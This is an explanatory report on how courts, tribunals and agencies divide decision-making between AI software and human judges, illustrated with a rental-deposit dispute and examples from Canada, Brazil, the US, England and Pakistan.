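# Dividing the work of judging between machines and human judges

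## What does deciding a case involve, and how can the work be divided?

Courts, tribunals and arbitral bodies settle disputes by establishing what happened, identifying the legal rules that apply and issuing a binding ruling. Clerks and other staff have long done part of this work for judges, and software now does some of it too. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025) describes Brazilian courts that build their own generative AI for core judicial tasks, and Chinese courts whose systems find similar cases and draft judgments. An allocation is a rule for which parts of deciding a case go to a machine, which go to a person, and in what order. Four allocations cover most of what courts use or propose. In triage, software sorts, ranks or routes cases before anyone decides them. Under sign-off, a machine drafts the ruling and a person must approve or change it before it takes effect. Under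 a machine-first allocation, a machine issues the ruling, which binds the parties unless one of them takes it to a person. In a second opinion, a machine assesses a ruling that a human judge has drafted or issued.

Under official policy in England and Wales, AI will support judicial decision-making and not replace it (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, October 2026). In *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary* (2026), Sir Geoffrey Vos, the head of civil justice there, expects economic pressure to take this further, with machines that "inform or direct" routine decisions, at first only where the parties agree. Words like "support" and "direct" are vague unless we specify which part of the work they refer to, and even a very small case has many parts.

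### The steps of one small case

Suppose a tenant moves out after six years and the landlord keeps £900 of a £1,200 deposit: £600 for repainting the living room and £300 for a scorched kitchen worktop. The tenant replies that the paint was old and that the scorch was there when she moved in, and she files a claim.

The first step is intake, in which someone collects the tenancy agreement, the photographs and the landlord's answer, and checks that the claim is complete and was filed within the time limit. The next is routing, which means choosing between a settlement channel, a decision on paper and a hearing, and giving the case a place in the queue. British deposit schemes already leave some of this to software. At one of them, TDS, an online system helps the parties exchange proposals and counter-proposals once they have disagreed about the money, according to the RICS Property Journal.

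If the landlord and tenant do not settle, somebody must find the facts, such as when the landlord last painted and who scorched the worktop. The evidence is usually thin and one-sided. In one Scottish case before the Housing and Property Chamber, the tenant insisted that he had left a brand-new property in good condition, and the landlord answered with an inventory firm's reports from before and after the tenancy. The decision-maker asks which account is more probable, and if neither is, the burden of proof decides the outcome. mydeposits' *An adjudicator's glossary of terms* (2021) explains that the landlord's side has to prove its entitlement because the deposit legally belongs to the tenant. So if nobody photographed the worktop at the start and both stories are equally credible, the landlord loses the £300. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) argued that language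 models struggle to judge whether claims about real events are true. Models have improved since, but a better model still cannot supply missing evidence such as the photograph.

The law is easy to find here. A landlord may charge for damage but not for fair wear and tear. Applying that rule takes more judgment. The DPS, another deposit scheme, tells landlords that an adjudicator is unlikely to award redecoration costs after a tenancy of five years or more, since the landlord would probably have had to redecorate anyway. The £600 claim therefore looks likely to fail. The worktop is harder, because even a tenant who scorched it should not have to buy the landlord a new one to replace one that was already old. The remaining steps are to write the reasons, order payment of a set sum by a set date and, if a party objects, hear an appeal. Every step before the appeal happens at first instance,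 the level where a case is first decided.

These steps are harder to separate than the list suggests. In a dispute over end-of-tenancy costs, the Housing and Property Chamber (2025) drew up questions for the parties. One was when the applicant had last decorated, which is a question of fact. Another was whether the damage went beyond wear and tear, and answering it requires applying a legal standard. A court that gives "only the facts" to a machine may therefore be giving it part of the judgment too. Test-builders have mostly kept to tasks that come before the judgment. *TriBench-Ko* (2026), a Korean benchmark, tests language models on summarising case law, retrieving precedents, extracting the legal issues and analysing what each piece of evidence is meant to prove. All four tasks prepare for a ruling, so a model could do well on every one without showing that it can decide a case.

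### What each allocation would hand to the machine

With triage, software would read the tenant's form, identify a small sum and a long tenancy, and send the claim to the paper track, perhaps behind an urgent eviction. A judge would do everything from finding the facts to making the order. The software could still do harm, for instance by sending to the paper track a case that depends on whether the tenant is telling the truth.

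Sign-off gives the machine much more of the work. The machine reads the photographs, picks the rule, applies it and drafts a decision that deducts nothing for the paint and £150 for the worktop, and returns £750 to the tenant. The judge can sign, amend or reject the draft, which has no effect until the judge signs it.

In a machine-first arrangement, the same text goes straight to the parties as an order before any person has read the file. If the landlord pays and the tenant accepts the £150 deduction, no person will ever read the file.

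When software gives a second opinion, the judge still does all the original work. Suppose the judge's draft ruling awards the landlord the full £600 for paint that was at least six years old. The software compares the draft with the file and with similar rulings, and flags the award as unusual. The judge may have a good reason for it, or may have misread the date.

### The choices behind the four

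The arrangements differ in their answers to a few questions, which also generate arrangements that have no common name.

| Allocation | Who sees the case first? | Who has the last word? | Does a person see every case? | What triggers the human's involvement? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Triage | Machine | Judge | Yes | The system, which sends each case to a judge |
| Sign-off | Machine | Judge | Yes, with a draft attached | The system, since no draft takes effect unsigned |
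| Machine-first ruling | Machine | Judge if a party appeals, otherwise the machine | No | A party |
| Second opinion | Judge | Judge | Yes | The judge asks for a check, or the system flags the ruling for another look |

A machine could, for example, rule on the easy deposit cases and pass the doubtful ones to a judge, so that the system, rather than a party, decides when a judge is needed. Private platforms have gone furthest in automating routine cases. *The implications of the development of artificial intelligence on the judiciary* (Vos, 2026) reports that eBay decides 60 million disputes a year and resolves 90% of them with no human intervention. For courts, Vos leaves open whether the law should keep a final appeal to a human judge in every case.

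What triggers a review determines who has to notice a mistake. If a party must request it, correction depends on that party understanding the ruling and thinking £150 is worth disputing. A system that refers the cases it rates as doubtful will miss those it gets wrong with high confidence. Judges who may ask for a check will tend to do so when they already feel unsure.

Practice can also differ from the written rule. Vos finds the line between machine-made and machine-assisted decisions the hardest problem in the area, because a machine will give its "assistance" in far less time than a judge needs to check it. A judge who signs forty deposit drafts in an afternoon is running something close to a machine-first system. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong, also moves practice toward such a system.

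So far, judges have mostly used AI for single steps, often on their own initiative. For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) emailed a random sample of 502 US federal judges in December 2025 and received 112 replies. Over 60% had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only about 22% did so daily or weekly. The most common use was legal research, at 30%. Only two judges (1.8%) used AI to draft documents filed in cases, such as orders and opinions, and the same share said they used it to "make decisions". LawSites, a legal technology news site, gives the margin of error as about nine percentage points either way. The low response rate is probably a bigger problem, since judges with strong views may have been more likely to answer. Self-reports are also unreliable, and fifteen judges who reported using a listed tool then said that they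 do not use AI in their work. AI use looks more advanced in Brazil, but no more transparent. For *Judiciário vive transição da IA sob entusiasmo, desconfiança e desafios para controle*, Galf (2026) interviewed a São Paulo judge who moved to a civil court assuming AI would help with the volume of cases, and who insists that his team checks everything. Yet only 5.5% of Brazilian judges systematically disclose their use of AI, according to official figures reported by Motta (2026) in *Uso de IA por juízes dispara, mas falta de transparência é lacuna*.

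### Fresh and deferential review

Human review of a decision can mean two quite different amounts of work. In fresh review, which lawyers call de novo, the reviewer decides the matter again and gives the first decision no weight. In deferential review, the reviewer lets the first decision stand unless it is clearly wrong.

Suppose the first decision-maker found, from one blurred photograph, that the tenant scorched the worktop. On fresh review, the appeal judge looks at the photograph and decides who scorched the worktop. On deferential review, the judge asks whether a sensible decision-maker could have read the photograph that way, and may uphold a finding the judge would not have made. Many legal systems use both kinds of review. US federal appeal courts generally decide questions of law afresh but accept a trial judge's findings of fact unless they are clearly erroneous.

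The same contrast between fresh review and deference arises when a judge signs off on a machine's draft, though no statute names it there. A judge who studies the file before opening the draft is doing something like fresh review, while one who starts with the draft and looks for faults is deferring, even if the rules call it something else.

### Error, delay and accountability

The first measure for comparing ways to divide the work is final error, the share of cases that still have the wrong result after all review. This percentage doesn't show whom the mistakes harm. Two systems might each get ten deposit cases in a hundred wrong, but one might harm landlords and tenants equally often while the other harms only tenants. A machine that splits the disputed amount whenever the evidence is inconclusive would look moderate, but it would regularly take money from tenants who should win outright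 under the burden of proof.

Delay runs from the filing of a claim to the last decision in it, including any appeal. How much time a machine can save depends heavily on how long cases take now. The DPS's *Communication improvements* puts the scheme's average time to adjudicate a dispute at under 13 days, down from 27 in December 2024. For courts, the Master of the Rolls's speech *What a difference a year makes* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary) contrasts a couple of minutes for an AI with a wait of perhaps two years for a judge. Users of the deposit scheme could save less than a fortnight on average, so even a modest rise in errors could outweigh the time saved, whereas a litigant facing two years might reasonably accept more risk.

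Accountability means that an identifiable person or body must give reasons for the ruling, answer challenges to it and correct any mistakes. A signature on the ruling identifies a person but does not prove that they read the file.

### Why "wrong" is hard to measure

Counting errors requires knowing which rulings are wrong, and there is no list of correct rulings to check against. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI advice to criminal judges, describes the legal correctness of an opinion and the appropriateness of a damages award as intrinsically difficult to measure. Sometimes the facts can't be recovered. In a dispute over a scorched worktop, for example, the only person who knows who did it may be a party to the case. The standard may also leave room for judgment, so two careful judges could value the damage at £100 and £180 without either making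 a mistake. And sometimes the law itself is in dispute. *At the boundary* (Ho, Nyarko and colleagues, 2026) lists how to train models "when law is contested" among the field's unsolved questions. Some errors are easy to identify, such as a misread date or an invented precedent, but a ruling that cites only real cases can still be wrong. Ho and colleagues cite a count of more than 1,600 cases in which AI hallucinations have arisen.

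Researchers therefore use stand-ins. The easiest is to count a ruling as an error if a higher court overturned it, but this misses errors that nobody appealed. Suppose 100 of 1,000 rulings are wrong, the losers appeal ten of those 100, and the higher court corrects eight. The measured error rate is then 0.8%, when the true rate is 10%. The count is also skewed, because parties with money and lawyers appeal more readily. Deferential review lowers it further, because higher courts deliberately uphold some doubtful rulings. Some reversals follow from new evidence or a change in the law and don't reflect a mistake by the first judge.

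Expert panels avoid the dependence on appeals. Several judges or lawyers decide the same file independently, and the researcher treats the majority view as correct. Panels are expensive, so samples stay small, and panellists usually work from paper, without seeing witnesses or facing the consequences of their decisions. They also disagree with one another. If a typical panellist disagrees with the majority in 15% of files, a machine that does so equally often may be no worse than a panellist, and the researcher cannot tell from the study whether the machine or the majority was right in those files. Panellists drawn from one profession will also share its habits, including any bad ones.

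A judge who releases a defendant before trial is partly making a prediction, which researchers can test against later arrests and missed court dates. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi chose criminal justice for their review because such events give comparatively clear benchmarks. But these benchmarks are incomplete, because nobody learns what a jailed defendant would have done if released, and arrest records reflect where the police were looking as well as who offended. Judges also weigh deterrence and retribution, so a decision that looks mistaken as a forecast may have been deliberate. In most civil disputes, later events can't test the decision, so nothing that happens after a ruling on a rental deposit, for example, will reveal who scorched the worktop.

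Even on a good benchmark, a machine's own score does not show how much error a given division of work will leave in the final decisions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi distinguish between how well a tool predicts, whether it predicts better than a judge, and how its advice affects the judge's decisions. A tool that predicts better than every judge could still leave decisions unchanged if judges routinely disregard it.

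## What happens when software sorts the cases and judges decide them?

Courts and agencies use triage for three different jobs, one of which removes people from some cases entirely. Triage looks like the most modest of the four allocations because it otherwise leaves the rulings to judges.

Using software to order the queue changes the least, since a judge still decides every case. Using it to assign cases to a track or a particular judge can change the result as well as the wait. The most ambitious approach is to have the software decide the easy cases and leave the rest to judges. The parties to an easy case then in effect get a machine-first ruling, and the quality of the arrangement depends on how well the software can tell easy cases from hard ones.

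### Splitting a docket by confidence

Computer scientists call the basic technique selective prediction. A model predicts how a case should come out and gives a score between 0 and 1 that estimates the chance the prediction is right. The court sets a threshold, and the machine's answer stands in cases that score above it. Judges decide the rest. Coverage is the share of cases the machine keeps, and selective risk is the error rate among them. If coverage is *c*, selective risk is *r* and judges get a share *h* of the cases sent to them wrong, the overall error rate is *c* × *r* + (1 − *c*) × *h*.

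Suppose a tribunal has 1,000 deposit cases and a judge needs half an hour for each. With invented but plausible error rates, two thresholds might compare like this:

| Threshold | Machine keeps | Machine's mistakes | Judges decide | Judges' mistakes | All mistakes | Judge hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 | 400 | 8 | 600 | 48 | 56 | 300 |
| 0.80 | 700 | 42 | 300 | 30 | 72 | 150 |

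Lowering the threshold saves 150 hours and adds 16 mistakes. The whole difference comes from the 300 cases that score between 0.80 and 0.95, in which the machine makes 34 mistakes and judges would have made 18. The machine's error rate at the lower threshold is 6% overall but 11% in that band, and the tribunal should look at the band's rate before moving the threshold. The judges' error rate also rises, from 8% to 10%, because they no longer decide the easy cases, although no judge has become worse.

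A low score shows that the machine may be wrong, but not that a judge would do better. If nobody photographed the worktop, the judge may be guessing too. Learning to defer addresses this by training the system on human decisions as well as correct outcomes, so that it estimates who is more likely to be right in each case. *When Should Humans Step In?* (Tan, Sagan and colleagues, 2026) cites Madras and colleagues (2018) and Mozannar and Sontag (2020) for this approach. The simplest version passes a case to a judge when the machine's expected error exceeds the judge's expected error plus the cost of the judge's time.

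Suppose a judge's time is justified only when it lowers the chance of error by more than five percentage points. A case in which the machine has a 30% chance of error and the judge 28% then stays with the machine, while one in which the machine has a 10% chance and the judge 2% goes to the judge. This is efficient, but a litigant might reasonably object that the closest cases most deserve a human hearing. The method also needs examples of human decisions marked right or wrong, which courts mostly lack.

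Software can refer part of a case to a person instead of the whole case. Tan and colleagues split a decision into factors and ask people about only some of them. In their linear model, the value of asking depends on how much a factor matters to the outcome and how much uncertainty remains after the AI's assessment. They tested this on about 3,400 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, with ten aspects to each review. Using 20–30% of the human information, they predicted final review scores about as well as with all of it. A deposit judge working this way might rule only on who scorched the worktop. But the experiment treated human assessments as the truth, so it shows that software can reproduce reviewers' conclusions with less human input, and those conclusions can be wrong. Legal factors also overlap more than the aspects of a review form do.

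### Confident mistakes and changing cases

All of this assumes that a higher score means a more reliable answer. Suppose some landlords submit a standard inventory form with invented entries. A model trained on honest forms may score these cases at 0.98. If the tribunal raises the threshold from 0.95 to 0.97 to send less reliable cases to the judges, it sends them honest cases and leaves the fraudulent ones with the machine.

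Change causes a similar problem because, as Ferrari and colleagues point out, predictive systems work from past data and perform poorly in situations outside the established patterns. If a new statute altered the rules on redecoration, the deposit files would look the same, and the scores could stay high even though the answers were now wrong.

Human decisions can change after a model has learned from them, as Canadian visitor visas show. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) uses models trained on past decisions to approve part of some visitor visa applications. When Canada's National Research Council reviewed the models, refusals were a relatively small class in the data, according to *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026). In 2024, Canada refused 54% of visitor visa applications, according to data the Toronto Star obtained (Singh, 2025). A rule learned from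 the earlier decisions could keep approving people whom officers would now refuse. The council endorsed retraining every three months, which shortens the lag between officers' decisions and the models but doesn't remove it.

The direct way to find confident mistakes is to have people decide some of the cases the machine would have kept. IRCC sends a percentage of the files picked for automatic approval to full human review, according to its *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022). In the deposit example, the machine keeps 400 cases at the higher threshold and gets eight wrong. An audit of 5% covers 20 files, and about two times in three it will find no mistakes. A national visa system can learn a lot from a small percentage, but a small tribunal would have to check a large part of its docket, which would use up much of the time it hoped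 to save.

### Systems that sort and leave the decision to people

The US Social Security Administration has run Quick Disability Determinations nationwide since 2008. A predictive model picks out new disability claims in which an award looks very likely and the evidence should be easy to verify. An examiner at a state agency reviews these claims first and still decides them. If the examiner can't make a fully favourable decision, the claim goes back to the ordinary process, so a wrong pick does the applicant little harm.

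The Social Security Administration's catalogue still had a live entry for the model's data, *Predictive Model For Quick Decision (PMD)*, which the agency modified in May 2026. CPA Practice Advisor's *Social Security Cuts Backlog of Disability Claims by 30%* (2026) reports that pending initial claims fell from 1.27 million in June 2024 to under 830,000, and that the average processing time was almost 45 days shorter than a year earlier. The quick track probably explains little of the improvement, since it was already running while the backlog grew. The software that checks the agency's draft decisions is a separate tool.

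Brazil's Supreme Court uses software to sort appeals by legal issue. The court hears an extraordinary appeal only if it raises a question that matters beyond the parties, a requirement called general repercussion. VICTOR, which the court introduced in 2019, turns scanned files into searchable text and flags appeals that may belong to one of 28 established themes. Ferrari and colleagues explain that the developers chose themes with enough past rulings to train on, and that the system returns "inconclusive" when it is uncertain. This is selective prediction, but it saves less work than in the deposit example because a civil servant makes the final determination whatever the output. Appeals that raise a new question in the vocabulary of a familiar theme are hard for such a system. VICTOR could confidently match one to the old theme, and the civil servant would have to notice the difference.

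The Superior Court of Justice, Brazil's highest court for non-constitutional matters, has a related system, Athos, which groups similar appeals so that one precedent can settle them. The court used Athos in 40% of the new recurring legal questions it recognised in 2020 and 2021. That figure measures how often the court used the system, not how accurately it grouped appeals.

The Crown Court, which tries serious crimes in England and Wales, was under pressure from a backlog of 80,200 cases at the end of December 2025, according to Computer Weekly's *Lammy announces AI legal assistants for Crown Courts at London Tech Week*. The UK government's *AI tech ambition to deliver smarter justice for victims* describes a tool to help judges schedule trials, which ministers announced in June 2026. The Law Gazette reported that the tool is meant to identify cases that are ready for trial and group similar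 hearings together. Ministers announced AI legal assistants at the same time, but these did not yet exist, according to New Law Journal's *Artificial intelligence roll-out to tackle Crown Court delays* (2026).

Scottish Legal News reported that the Ministry of Justice promised "highly controlled" testing and no role for AI in judicial decision-making. The second promise covers less than it seems to, because listing is a judicial responsibility in England, and the trial date matters a great deal to a defendant in custody. The Law Society's chief executive asked for a thorough evaluation of the pilot. That evaluation should easily detect cases the tool wrongly marks as ready. If a key witness statement is missing, for example, the trial collapses and everyone in the courtroom knows. Ready cases wrongly marked as unready are harder to detect because they just keep waiting with 80,000 others.

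### Software that may approve but may not refuse

IRCC began using its visitor visa models in 2018 for applications from China and India, and extended them to all other countries in January 2022. The software applies "if-then" rules, some of which machine learning derived from past decisions. If a file satisfies the rules, for example because Canada has approved the same traveller within the past ten years, the software approves the applicant's eligibility. An officer then checks admissibility, which covers security and criminal records, and makes the final decision. The software sorts the remaining files by complexity and sends them to officers, who assess eligibility themselves. No tool may refuse an application or recommend a refusal, according to IRCC's *Question Period Note* (2026).

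This approach has spread well beyond visitor visas. IRCC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* reports that such automation has assessed more than 7 million applications across the department's programmes. According to IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department*, the software also gives final approval to some electronic travel authorisations, a lighter form of entry permission.

The one-sided rule protects applicants from the mistake that would hurt them most, a refusal that no person has considered. In exchange, some applications are wrongly approved, and the public bears the consequences. This risk is limited for visitor visas because an officer still sees the file and may reconsider eligibility.

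IRCC also keeps the triage rules and the system's analysis from officers, so that they can't simply follow them. This only partly works, because an officer who receives a file with eligibility still undecided can infer that the software did not pass it. IRCC seems to expect this inference, since it trains officers not to treat the lack of automatic approval as a reason to refuse. Officers have to apply that training under time pressure. Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed, an immigration lawyer interviewed for New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*, cites internal figures suggesting that officers spend under two minutes on each temporary resident application. She argues that once a file is flagged as high-risk, officers tend to look for reasons to refuse it.

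Such flags come from a separate IRCC tool that looks for patterns in confirmed cases of misuse. The department uses these patterns to pick applications for extra verification. IRCC says the tool's outputs do not go directly to the officers who decide. Even so, "approve-only" describes only the eligibility software, not all the software that processes an application before it reaches an officer.

Courts could use this design only for some of their work. A visa applicant faces the state, so no private party loses when the software approves an application automatically. In the deposit dispute, any money the software awards to the tenant is money it refuses the landlord. The design suits requests with one interested party, such as an application to waive a court fee, or steps that the other side does not oppose.

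### What the slow queue costs

IRCC reports that its software lets officers assess the eligibility of simple visitor visa files 87% faster. This figure covers only one step, and only for the easiest files. The effect on other applicants depends on how the department uses the time it saves.

Suppose an office receives 500 easy and 500 hard applications a week. Easy ones take an officer 15 minutes and hard ones 45, so the office needs 500 officer hours a week. Software that handles the easy ones saves 125 of those hours. If all the officers stay and move to the hard applications, the backlog of hard applications shrinks. If management cuts 150 hours because the automation looks like a success, officers can finish only about 467 hard applications a week, and the backlog grows by about 33 every week. The average wait across all applicants might still fall for months, since half of them now get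 an answer almost at once.

Auditors found something similar in Canada's permanent residence programmes, where IRCC uses a comparable approve-only tool for spouses and partners. In *Reports of the Auditor General of Canada to the Parliament of Canada* (2023), the Office of the Auditor General of Canada criticised the department for not checking whether the tool reduced processing times for all applicants, and for not moving staff to keep waits roughly equal between files the tool assessed and files officers assessed by hand. The auditors told the House of Commons of Canada that applicants the tool passed got faster decisions while others continued to wait a long time. IRCC replied that it had been monitoring the tool and would do more. The audit did not cover visitor visas, but splitting files into two queues affects waiting times there in the same way.

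Many people in the slow queue have good applications. For visitor records, which let people extend a stay in Canada, officers approve most of the files that the software did not pass, according to IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications*. These applicants wait longer for the same approval. The delays probably don't fall at random, because rules drawn from past approvals favour people who resemble those whom officers approved before. A first-time traveller can therefore wait longer than a frequent one with an equally good case. If past officers were biased against some nationalities, an approve-only tool could continue that bias through longer waits, even though it refuses no one.

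### Mistakes with nothing to appeal

A refused visa applicant receives written reasons, can ask IRCC to reconsider and can go to the Federal Court, but an applicant whom the software wrongly sends to the slow queue receives no notice or reasons. Yameena Ansari, another lawyer interviewed by New Canadian Media, said that applicants have no formal way to challenge a triage classification, and that the records they can obtain contain no simple note of whether automated triage was involved. Applicants who are later refused can challenge the refusal, but the court will review the officer's decision, not the routing.

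Some triage is also exempt from checks that would come before any appeal. Canada requires an algorithmic impact assessment, a scored questionnaire about a system's risks, for tools that make or recommend administrative decisions. Canada's immigration department (IRCC) says a tool that only assigns files to officers doesn't need one. The visitor visa system has an assessment because the system also approves eligibility. The assessment rated the effect on individuals' rights and freedoms as "little to no impact". The reasons given included that the system only triages and automates only approvals.

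Das and colleagues compare that rating with what applicants write on Reddit. One woman wanted her parents with her for the birth of her child in November, but they had been refused visitor visas, and she was unsure whether to reapply immediately or wait until the next year. Others compared waits of 270 and 400 days and tried to work out their own place in the queue. These posts are weak evidence about the software, because only about 5% of the 3,227 collected concerned visitor visas specifically, and nobody posting could know whether triage had caused a delay or a refusal. The applicants' uncertainty is still informative, because people who can't tell that a machine has misrouted them won't complain about it.

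Legislators can create a remedy for bad routing. Under Brazil's Code of Civil Procedure, when a court suspends a case to wait for the decision in a test case, a party can argue that their case raises a different question and ask for it to proceed. That remedy works because the party knows about the suspension, but parties get no such notice when software places their case low in a ranked list.

Agencies can look for routing mistakes themselves, but the usual audit misses people who should have passed and didn't. IRCC's human review covers automatically approved files, so it can catch only people who should not have passed. To find people wrongly sent to the slow queue, the department could count how often officers approve a slow-queue file without asking for more documents, and break the figures down by nationality and visa office. It could also send a small random sample of slow-queue files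 to officers straight away and see how many they approve.

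## What happens when a machine drafts the ruling and a judge signs it?

When a machine drafts the ruling and a judge signs it, how much the judge still decides depends largely on whether the judge sees the draft before or after reaching a view.

### An AI arbitrator for construction disputes

In arbitration, the parties take their dispute to a private decision-maker, who issues a binding ruling called an award. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a US non-profit that administers such cases, launched an "AI arbitrator" on 3 November 2025. It covers construction disputes with two parties and no live witnesses, according to the AAA's *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025).

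The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitration Explained* describes how software can draft an arbitration award. Suppose a subcontractor claims $40,000 for extra wiring, and the contractor answers that nobody approved the work in writing. Both must opt in to using the software, or the case follows the ordinary process. Each side then uploads its claims, exhibits and legal authorities. The software summarises them, and the parties check and correct the summaries. Next, it identifies the key issues and builds a narrative and a timeline, on which the parties can also comment. It then analyses each issue and drafts an award. A human arbitrator trained to use the tool reviews the draft, revises it as needed and issues the award.

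The parties can catch mistakes in the summary, but not in the draft award. If the summary gives the wrong date for an email about the wiring, the contractor will probably notice. The American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* explains that the parties do not see the draft award. If the draft wrongly treats a site manager's text message as written approval, only the human arbitrator can correct that legal mistake before the award binds them.

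Descriptions of the process differ on when the arbitrator gets involved. The association's answers put the human review after the draft. The law firm Dechert says the arbitrator first evaluates the case summary and the parties' feedback, then directs the software to produce a legal analysis and a draft. In that version, the arbitrator can form a view before any draft exists, although a machine wrote the summary that informs that view.

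The association trained the system on about 1,400 of its own documents-only cases and refined it with examples labelled by experts, according to Law360's *The AI Arbitrator* (2025). A speaker quoted by Mayer Brown (2025) said the aim is to "replicate a human judgment". This treats past awards as the right answers. If construction arbitrators tend to split the difference over unapproved extras, the drafts will probably do so too, and a reviewer from the same profession may see nothing wrong. The training data also limits how far the service can spread, since few other fields have many cases that arbitrators decided without witnesses.

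The association reports that cases finish 20–25% faster and cost at least 35% less. But it published these figures in October 2025, before the launch, and they come from "early testing" of unstated size. At the end of May 2026 the tool still handled only a narrow set of cases, according to KJK's *AAA-ICDR Introduces AI Arbitrator* (2026). The association does not appear to have published any 2026 figures on how many parties have used it or how often arbitrators changed the drafts. Even if arbitrators were known to change only 3% of drafts, the drafts might be excellent or the arbitrators might barely be reading them, and only experiments with known errors can show which.

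### Tentative rulings in Los Angeles

The Los Angeles County Superior Court began a pilot in February 2026 with Learned Hand, a company whose "AI clerk" runs on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The software can summarise hundreds of pages of filings and draw on samples of a judge's writing, according to KFI AM 640's *L.A. County Courts Test AI Tool to Help Judges Write Rulings* (2026). CalMatters' *California judges are testing a new AI clerk* puts the contract at roughly $314,000. David Slayton, the court's executive officer, told CalMatters that six judges and their research attorneys mainly use the tool to do research, summarise motions and help draft tentative rulings.

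A tentative ruling is a provisional decision that a California judge releases before a hearing so that the lawyers can aim their arguments at it. In many of the state's courts, it becomes the order if neither side asks to argue. Litigants in Los Angeles can therefore challenge the reasoning before it takes effect, which parties before the AI arbitrator can't do. However, they may not know that software helped write the ruling, whereas both sides in the arbitration have agreed to use AI. The court's policy requires disclosure only when generative AI wrote the entire document, and the court would not tell CalMatters whether litigants know about the testing.

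It is also unclear how the court uses the tool. A spokesperson said that the court is testing it on motions that judges have already decided, and is months, if not years, away from implementing it. This is hard to reconcile with Slayton's account. The contract also permits testing on live cases. Wu (2026), in *Judges using AI to draft rulings, prepare for hearings*, reports that Samantha Jessner, one of the judges testing Learned Hand, described using it as a research aide and said that she also uses AI to help draft rulings.

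The court can test the tool on old motions, at no risk to anyone, by comparing each draft with the ruling that a judge reached unaided. This can't show how a draft would have influenced the judge, which the court can learn only from cases where a judge sees a draft before ruling. Learned Hand says it tests for accuracy and bias but had not published results when CalMatters reported in 2026. The court says it will review the tool every quarter against the standards it applies to law clerks.

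Neighbouring Riverside County has been more cautious. Seven attorneys there have access under a $10,000 agreement and use the tool mainly for research memos. The court says nobody uses it to draft tentative rulings.

The pilot covers only certain civil motions, but the Los Angeles contract also allows the tool to be used on requests to exclude evidence in criminal cases and requests for relief after a conviction. At a lunch for judges in March, two senior colleagues said the tool might one day help with petitions from prisoners who say that racial bias tainted their conviction or sentence. It would draft a tentative decision on whether a petition should go forward. The court denies having such a plan. One judge at the lunch worried that courts would use the tool's output as a reference point and "get stuck to that initial analysis".

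### Drafting before and after the decision

That judge's worry applies mainly to drafts a judge receives before deciding. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, told Wu that in areas of law he knows well, he sometimes has AI draft a ruling after he has decided the case. Christopher Patterson, a chief judge in Florida, described starting from a draft and adding facts and case law to it. Both say that AI does not decide their cases. Rodriguez's claim is easier to believe because he can check the draft against a decision he has already made.

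Suppose the deposit judge reads the file, concludes that the tenant owes £110 for the scorched worktop, and then asks for a draft. If the figure in the draft is £150, the judge notices the discrepancy. Now suppose the draft comes first. The judge asks only whether £150 is reasonable, and it is, because careful judges might pick anything from £100 to £180. The judge signs, and the tenant pays £40 more, though no one has made an identifiable error. Over a thousand such cases, the software would set the usual award for scorched worktops.

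A draft also selects the facts. If it omits the tenant's photograph of the kitchen, a judge who starts from the draft may never learn that the photograph exists, whereas a judge who has read the file will notice the omission. Judges also have an incentive to agree with the draft, because they can simply sign it, while disagreeing means going back to the evidence and writing new reasons. That extra work is hardest for the overloaded judges the software is supposed to help.

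Clerks have long drafted rulings for judges, sometimes before the judge had settled on a result, and defenders of early machine drafts can cite this practice. A good clerk's draft can sway a judge in the same way a machine's can. But while one clerk's habits affect one judge's cases, a single drafting system could serve every judge in a court and push all of them in the same direction.

Having software draft the ruling after the judge decides has a drawback too. Judges sometimes discover while writing that they can't justify the result they had in mind, and they change it. Software can produce fluent reasons for either side, so a judge who delegates the writing may not notice the problem. Rodriguez also uses AI before hearings to build timelines, and he might ask it to identify weaknesses in a plaintiff's argument, so it may have influenced his decision before he asks for a draft.

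Outsiders can't see whether the judge's decision or the machine's draft came first. A Canadian decision set aside an arbitral award because the arbitrator had relied too heavily on AI. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* raises the question of how anyone could detect such reliance when a ruling has no glaring faults, such as invented cases. Judges can miss even glaring faults. Wu reports that two US federal judges issued documents containing false quotations and citations to nonexistent cases, which the judges attributed to a clerk and an intern using AI. The lawyers in the cases raised the alarm.

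### The JudgeGPT trial in Pakistan

The best evidence on what AI assistance does to a working court system comes from Pakistan. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly assigned 1,559 volunteer trial judges, about half of the country's trial judiciary, from 118 courts to three groups. The researchers built a chatbot called JudgeGPT (also the title of the article by Ferrari and colleagues) with Pakistan's Federal Judicial Academy, using OpenAI's GPT-4 models, which are now several generations old. When a judge asks a question, the software searches about 129,000 Pakistani rulings and statutes, adds the ten most relevant passages to the question, and cites them in footnotes that the judge can open.

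| Group | Judges | JudgeGPT access | Training | Logins per judge, compared with control | Prompts per judge, compared with control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Targeted training | 1,197 | Yes | Six lectures on using the tool in judicial work | +56 | +212 |
| Generic training | 180 | Yes | General course on technology and law | +10 | +25 |
| Control | 182 | No | Same general course | – | – |

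Training therefore greatly increased use, but most judges did not keep it up. Out of 1,531 accounts, active users peaked at 692 in March 2025 and had fallen to 234 by May 2026. In the follow-up survey, 55% of the control group said that they too used generative AI in their judicial work at least once or twice a week, presumably through public chatbots.

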